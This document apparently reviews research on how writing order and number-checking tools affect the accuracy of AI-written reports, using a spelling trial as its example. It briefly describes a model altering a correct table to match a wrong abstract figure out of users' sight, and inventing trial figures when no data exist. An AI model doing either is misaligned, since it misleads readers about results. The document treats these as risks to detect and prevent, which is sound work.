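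That is a very large effect, and it fits the earlier finding that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes when they reasoned before answering. But Yu and colleagues tested only one ordinary model, a small one from 2024 that had no hidden reasoning, and all their problems required arithmetic. If a program has already calculated the 18% and saved it, the model only has to copy it into the abstract, so writing the abstract first should do much less harm.

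*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect on a puzzle about a car wash, though a single puzzle adds little evidence. A prompt that guided the model through its reasoning stopped helping when other instructions made the model give its conclusion first.

An experiment on reports would need to keep the log, the request and the model the same, and vary only whether the summary came before or after the body. It would also need to score the summary and the body separately, because writing the summary last could make the summary more accurate but the body less well organised.

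### What summary-last writing gives up

A summary written first can guide the text that follows. *Summarize, Outline, and Elaborate* (2020) describes a model that wrote a short summary of each segment before the segment itself. Its best version scored higher than a plain model that wrote no summaries, but results were worse when segments were too long or too short. The summaries that guided the text were also much harder for the model to predict than the text itself. An outline without findings gives some of the same guidance with less risk.

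Writing the summary last also means that someone watching the report appear on a screen has to wait for it. Yu and colleagues point to the pyramid principle, a rule of business writing that puts the conclusion before the arguments. A program can satisfy this rule in the finished document by moving the summary to the top, but that doesn't shorten the wait. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a body of 9,000 tokens would take three minutes. The delay doesn't matter for a report that someone will read tomorrow. In a live conversation, the program could show the questions that the report will answer while the model writes the body.

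### Drafting in hidden reasoning

A model can draft the body in hidden reasoning, then write the visible report with the summary first. The reader still waits for the draft, and the model writes much of the report twice, but nobody has to rearrange the text.

Drafting the body in hidden reasoning first helps only with figures that the draft works out, so a bare outline isn't enough. The visible body may also differ from the draft. The model could draft a correct table, put the wrong figure in the abstract, and then change the table to match. A person with access to the draft could spot this, but many users can't see a model's full reasoning.

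The experiments on short answers suggest that drafting would help with calculation. None of them tested a full hidden draft of a long report.

Giving a model extra computation without written working is a weaker substitute. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which a model processed meaningless "pause" tokens before it answered. The tokens allowed more computation but left no intermediate results for the model to read back. They helped models trained with them from the start more than models with ordinary pretraining. They also leave no written working for a person to check against the log.

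### Rewriting the summary from the finished body

Someone with a report written from front to back can delete its summary and ask the model for a new one based on the body. This removes references to material that the body doesn't contain and figures that contradict it.

Rewriting the summary afterwards can't undo any influence the old one had on the body. Suppose, as before, that 100 reports begin with a wrong 23% and 60 of the bodies change to match it. Rewriting would correct the summaries of the other 40, but new summaries of the 60 altered bodies would still give 23%. When there is a choice, it is safer to write the body without any summary in view.

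The instructions for the rewrite also matter. To revise abstracts, Da Silva and colleagues used a prompt that told the model not to add anything that wasn't in the input. That rule should remove an unsupported claim that the tool saved teachers an hour a week. It helps less when an abstract leaves out an unfavourable result, such as that essays didn't improve. It would be better to also tell the model to include the body's main unfavourable result and the limits on who took part.

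### Filling in numbers from result files

The model can write a name in place of each figure, as in "errors fell FALL_ALL_PUPILS per cent among PUPILS_ENROLLED pupils", and a program can then replace the names with values from the result files. In LaTeX, a typesetting system that many scientists use, an author can do this with macros, short commands that stand for longer text.

If the abstract and the table both take a figure from the same named value, the figure can't differ between them. The model can even write the summary before the analysis has finished, much as researchers leave blanks for the results in a registered report. If no trial took place, there is no results file, and the program that fills in the figures can stop instead of printing a number.

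If the model writes "errors fell" around an inserted number and errors actually rose by 3%, the report will describe a fall of minus 3%. To prevent this, the model could write one sentence for each possible direction and let the program choose. The model could also make a mistake with the macro's name and insert the figure for Year 5 where the sentence describes all pupils. And if an agent types 23 into a macro's definition by hand, the number will look connected to a file when it isn't.

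Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, describe a more thorough system called data-to-paper. Given a dataset, it chooses a question, writes and runs the analysis code, makes tables and writes a paper. It handles the numbers in the results section like this:

1. A program gives every number in the tables and other output a unique label.
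2. The model must attach the matching label to each number it writes.
3. If the model needs a number that isn't in the output, it writes a formula with an explanation, and the program does the calculation. The fall in spelling errors would be (10.0 − 8.2) / 10.0 × 100.
4. The program checks that every number has a label and that the label matches its source.
5. If a value is missing, the model must write a placeholder such as "unknown", and the program then abandons the whole run.

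In the finished paper, a reader can click on a number to see its formula, then the table it came from, the output file behind the table, and the line of code that produced the file.

Abandoning the run is a strict response, but it means that a model can stop a bad paper by admitting to a gap.

Ifargan and colleagues describe these links for the results section but not for the abstract. They ended some runs after the title and abstract step to make fewer model calls, which suggests that the system drafts both after the analysis but before the rest of the text. The abstract would need the same links to be protected in this way.

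Researchers checked ten papers for which data-to-paper had chosen its own question. The tables in all ten correctly reported the analysis, but two papers contained serious errors. In one of them, the analysis was right but the conclusions went beyond what the analysis had tested. The researchers also asked the system ten times to repeat a published study of newborn babies. It got the analysis right every time but misinterpreted the results twice. With a second study, which compared several prediction methods, it failed in 90% of runs with a broad goal and in 10% to 20% with a goal that required fewer models. Even with the broad goal, two or three short comments from a person during a run were enough to produce accurate papers.

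These error rates don't show whether linking the numbers helps, because Ifargan and colleagues produced the papers without the links. The rates are also long out of date, since they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But correct tables didn't prevent wrong conclusions, and a link from a conclusion to a table wouldn't have shown that the conclusion followed from the table.

Other systems rely more on instructions. The writing prompt in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) names the result files that the model should consult and warns that the original idea was only a hypothesis. It also lets the model change the rounding and format of the numbers. Such a prompt directs the model to the right information, but an instruction alone doesn't stop the model from copying the wrong row from those files.

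Showing the model less material may reduce that kind of mistake. The system in *OmniScientist* (2026) drafts one section at a time, using only the part of the experiment record that belongs to that section. Data-to-paper also limits what the model sees at each step, to avoid mixing relevant and irrelevant information. This approach suits a section on dictation errors better than an abstract, which has to draw on the whole project.

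### Checking each number against its source

A finished report may contain hundreds of numbers that no program inserted. *ReasFlow* (2026) describes a research assistant for applied mathematics that writes introductions and marks claims in them that the source material doesn't directly support. The marks are useful, but the same tool writes the claims and selects which ones to mark.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an independent checker that uses fixed rules and no language model. It looks for each number's source in five steps.

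The checker extracts decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation from the paper if they have at least two significant digits. It also records the 160 characters around each number in a sentence, and the row label, column header and caption for each number in a table. It then lists every number in the agent's result files with the label or line it came from. This second list leaves out numbers from the paper, the code and the agent's notes, since a number that an agent has only written down isn't evidence of an experiment.

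A result's value matches if it rounds to the number in the paper. The checker also treats 0.18 as a match for 18%.

**Scoring the context.** For each match, the checker compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to the result:

score = shared words / (√(words in either) × √(words around the number in the paper))

If the paper has nine relevant words, the result's label has four, and three words appear in both, there are ten different words in total and the score is about 0.32. The strict version of the checker requires at least 0.12.

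A wrong number could score well by chance if the files contain many similar results, so the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the number being checked. For 18%, the decoys would be the other even percentages from 8% to 28%. The number passes only if it scores higher than every decoy.

The checker labels a number "certified" if the number passes both tests, "untraced" if the checker finds no usable match for the value, and "unattributed" if it finds a match but can't confirm that the match is the right source.

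One paper in the sample gave an entropy (a measure of disorder) of 0.8749. The files contained the value 0.87487 under a label containing the words "half chain entropy bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as the result for a method of processing sensor data. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker left it unattributed. The people who labelled the numbers agreed with both verdicts.

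A simpler program that only searched the files for the value would have accepted 0.1000. In the two samples that people labelled, this kind of search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were in the files but misattributed.

People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers (92%) that the strict checker certified. The checker rejected misattributed numbers mainly because of the context score. The decoys did little to catch those, but they cut the share of deliberately false values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. They would matter more if agents invented more of their numbers.

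The checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper, after an adjustment for the high share of certified numbers in the sample. People could trace 80 of the 126 labelled numbers that the checker failed to certify, so treating an uncertified number as false would usually be a mistake.

Misses commonly happen because a sentence reports several numbers and the words about the others dilute the match. Abstracts contain many such sentences, so the checker may do worse on them than on the body. It also skips whole numbers, such as the number of pupils, 412. In the spelling trial, it could certify the 18% only if a program had saved that result under a clear label. A log of individual error counts would not be enough, because it would support the figure without containing it.

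Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 each number with its context and the three best matches from the files. Claude accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's seven. The two methods worked best together, and in a set of 129 numbers not used to tune them, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable. The researchers suggest letting the checker certify what it can, then using a language model to decide which of the remaining numbers a person should look at first.

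They expect that inserting values directly from result files would remove most of the misattribution they found, but they didn't test this. Neither method checks the experiment itself. If the program that analysed the spelling log averaged the wrong column, both methods would put the wrong percentage in the abstract, even though it could be traced correctly to its source.

### Models that can write out of order

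Some language models don't have to write from front to back. In infilling, a model receives the text on both sides of a gap and writes what goes between. It could write the body of the spelling report below an empty space and then fill the space with an abstract, which has the same effect as writing the abstract last and moving it to the top.

Diffusion language models don't have to write text from start to finish. The usual kind starts with a row of blanks and predicts a token for every blank at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, leaves the other positions blank, and repeats until the text is complete. In principle, it could fill in the averages in a results table before the percentage in the abstract above the table.

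These models have moved beyond small experiments. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Interface to Inference*, list open models with 7 billion to 100 billion parameters and commercial ones from Google DeepMind and Inception Labs. The models can fill several positions at once, which developers have so far used mainly to make them faster.

Yu and colleagues compared LLaDA, an open diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, with Qwen on their hidden-number problems:

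| Model | How it chose the next token to fix | Correct: reasoning first | Correct: answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA | Most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA | Left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

LLaDA lost much less accuracy than Qwen when the answer came first. With the confidence method, it typically settled on answers to the easiest problems after about 10 of 256 steps and to the hardest after about 203, but it got only one of the 109 hardest problems right. Being able to write in any order can't explain the whole difference from Qwen, because LLaDA still did better on answer-first problems when it had to write from left to right. The ordinary model that reasoned first had the best result in the table.

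The advantage shrank as the text got longer, and a full report has thousands of tokens. LLaDA found the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps when it had space for 64 tokens, but with space for 256 it took 20 to 87 steps and was less accurate.

Other studies found that diffusion models make little use of their freedom to write out of order. Kim and colleagues had open models write Python programs, and the programs closely resembled ones that the same models wrote from left to right. They attribute this partly to uncertainty about position. A model may give a high probability to a line appearing somewhere in a program but not to any particular place for it, so it fills in the next few words instead. Similarly, a model might give a high probability to "18%" appearing in an abstract but not to its being the twelfth token or the fortieth. Kim and colleagues built one model that can insert tokens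 later and another that chooses which larger segment to write next. Both wrote in a freer order and improved on some tests of code or school mathematics, but none of these tests involved a report.

Free order can also make reasoning less varied. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in a programming test. It solved 21.3% of the problems only when it worked from left to right, and 0.6% only when it chose its own order. On other tests, they found that the model tended to postpone words such as "therefore" and "since". By the time it returned to them, the text on either side was fixed, so it chose a connecting word to fit a conclusion already written. An ordinary model does something similar when it writes a discussion to fit an early abstract. On a single attempt, however, free order often did as well as left to right or better.

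Writing order has affected results in older models too. Ford, Duckworth and colleagues (2018), in *The Importance of Generation Order in Language Modeling*, trained models to write part of each sentence first and fill in the rest afterwards. Quality varied widely with the order, although in theory an ideal model would do equally well in any order. The best order started with function words such as "the" and "of".

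None of these methods adds information about the trial. If the prompt contains only a request, the figures will still be guesses based on trials in general, whether a diffusion model writes the table first, the abstract first, or both at once. Adjusting both parts together may even make the invented report more consistent.

For the spelling trial, the remedies would have these effects:

| Remedy | No trial took place | The model has the log but no body | The model has a draft of the body |
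|---|---|---|---|
| Write the body first | The model invents the table and summarises it | It can calculate 18% before writing the abstract | The draft already does this |
| Draft in hidden reasoning | The draft contains the invented figure | Helps if the draft includes the averages | The draft still needs checking against the log |
| Rewrite the summary | The new abstract matches the invented table | Corrects 23% to 18%, unless the table has changed to fit | Removes contradictions between abstract and draft |
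| Insert numbers from files | The figure stays blank | Prints 18% if the model names the right result | Gives the same figure in both places |
| Check numbers against sources | Certifies nothing | Can certify 18% if a program saved it | Can find figures in the draft that have no source |
| Write out of order | The model invents both parts | It may settle the averages before the abstract | It can fill in the abstract from the draft |
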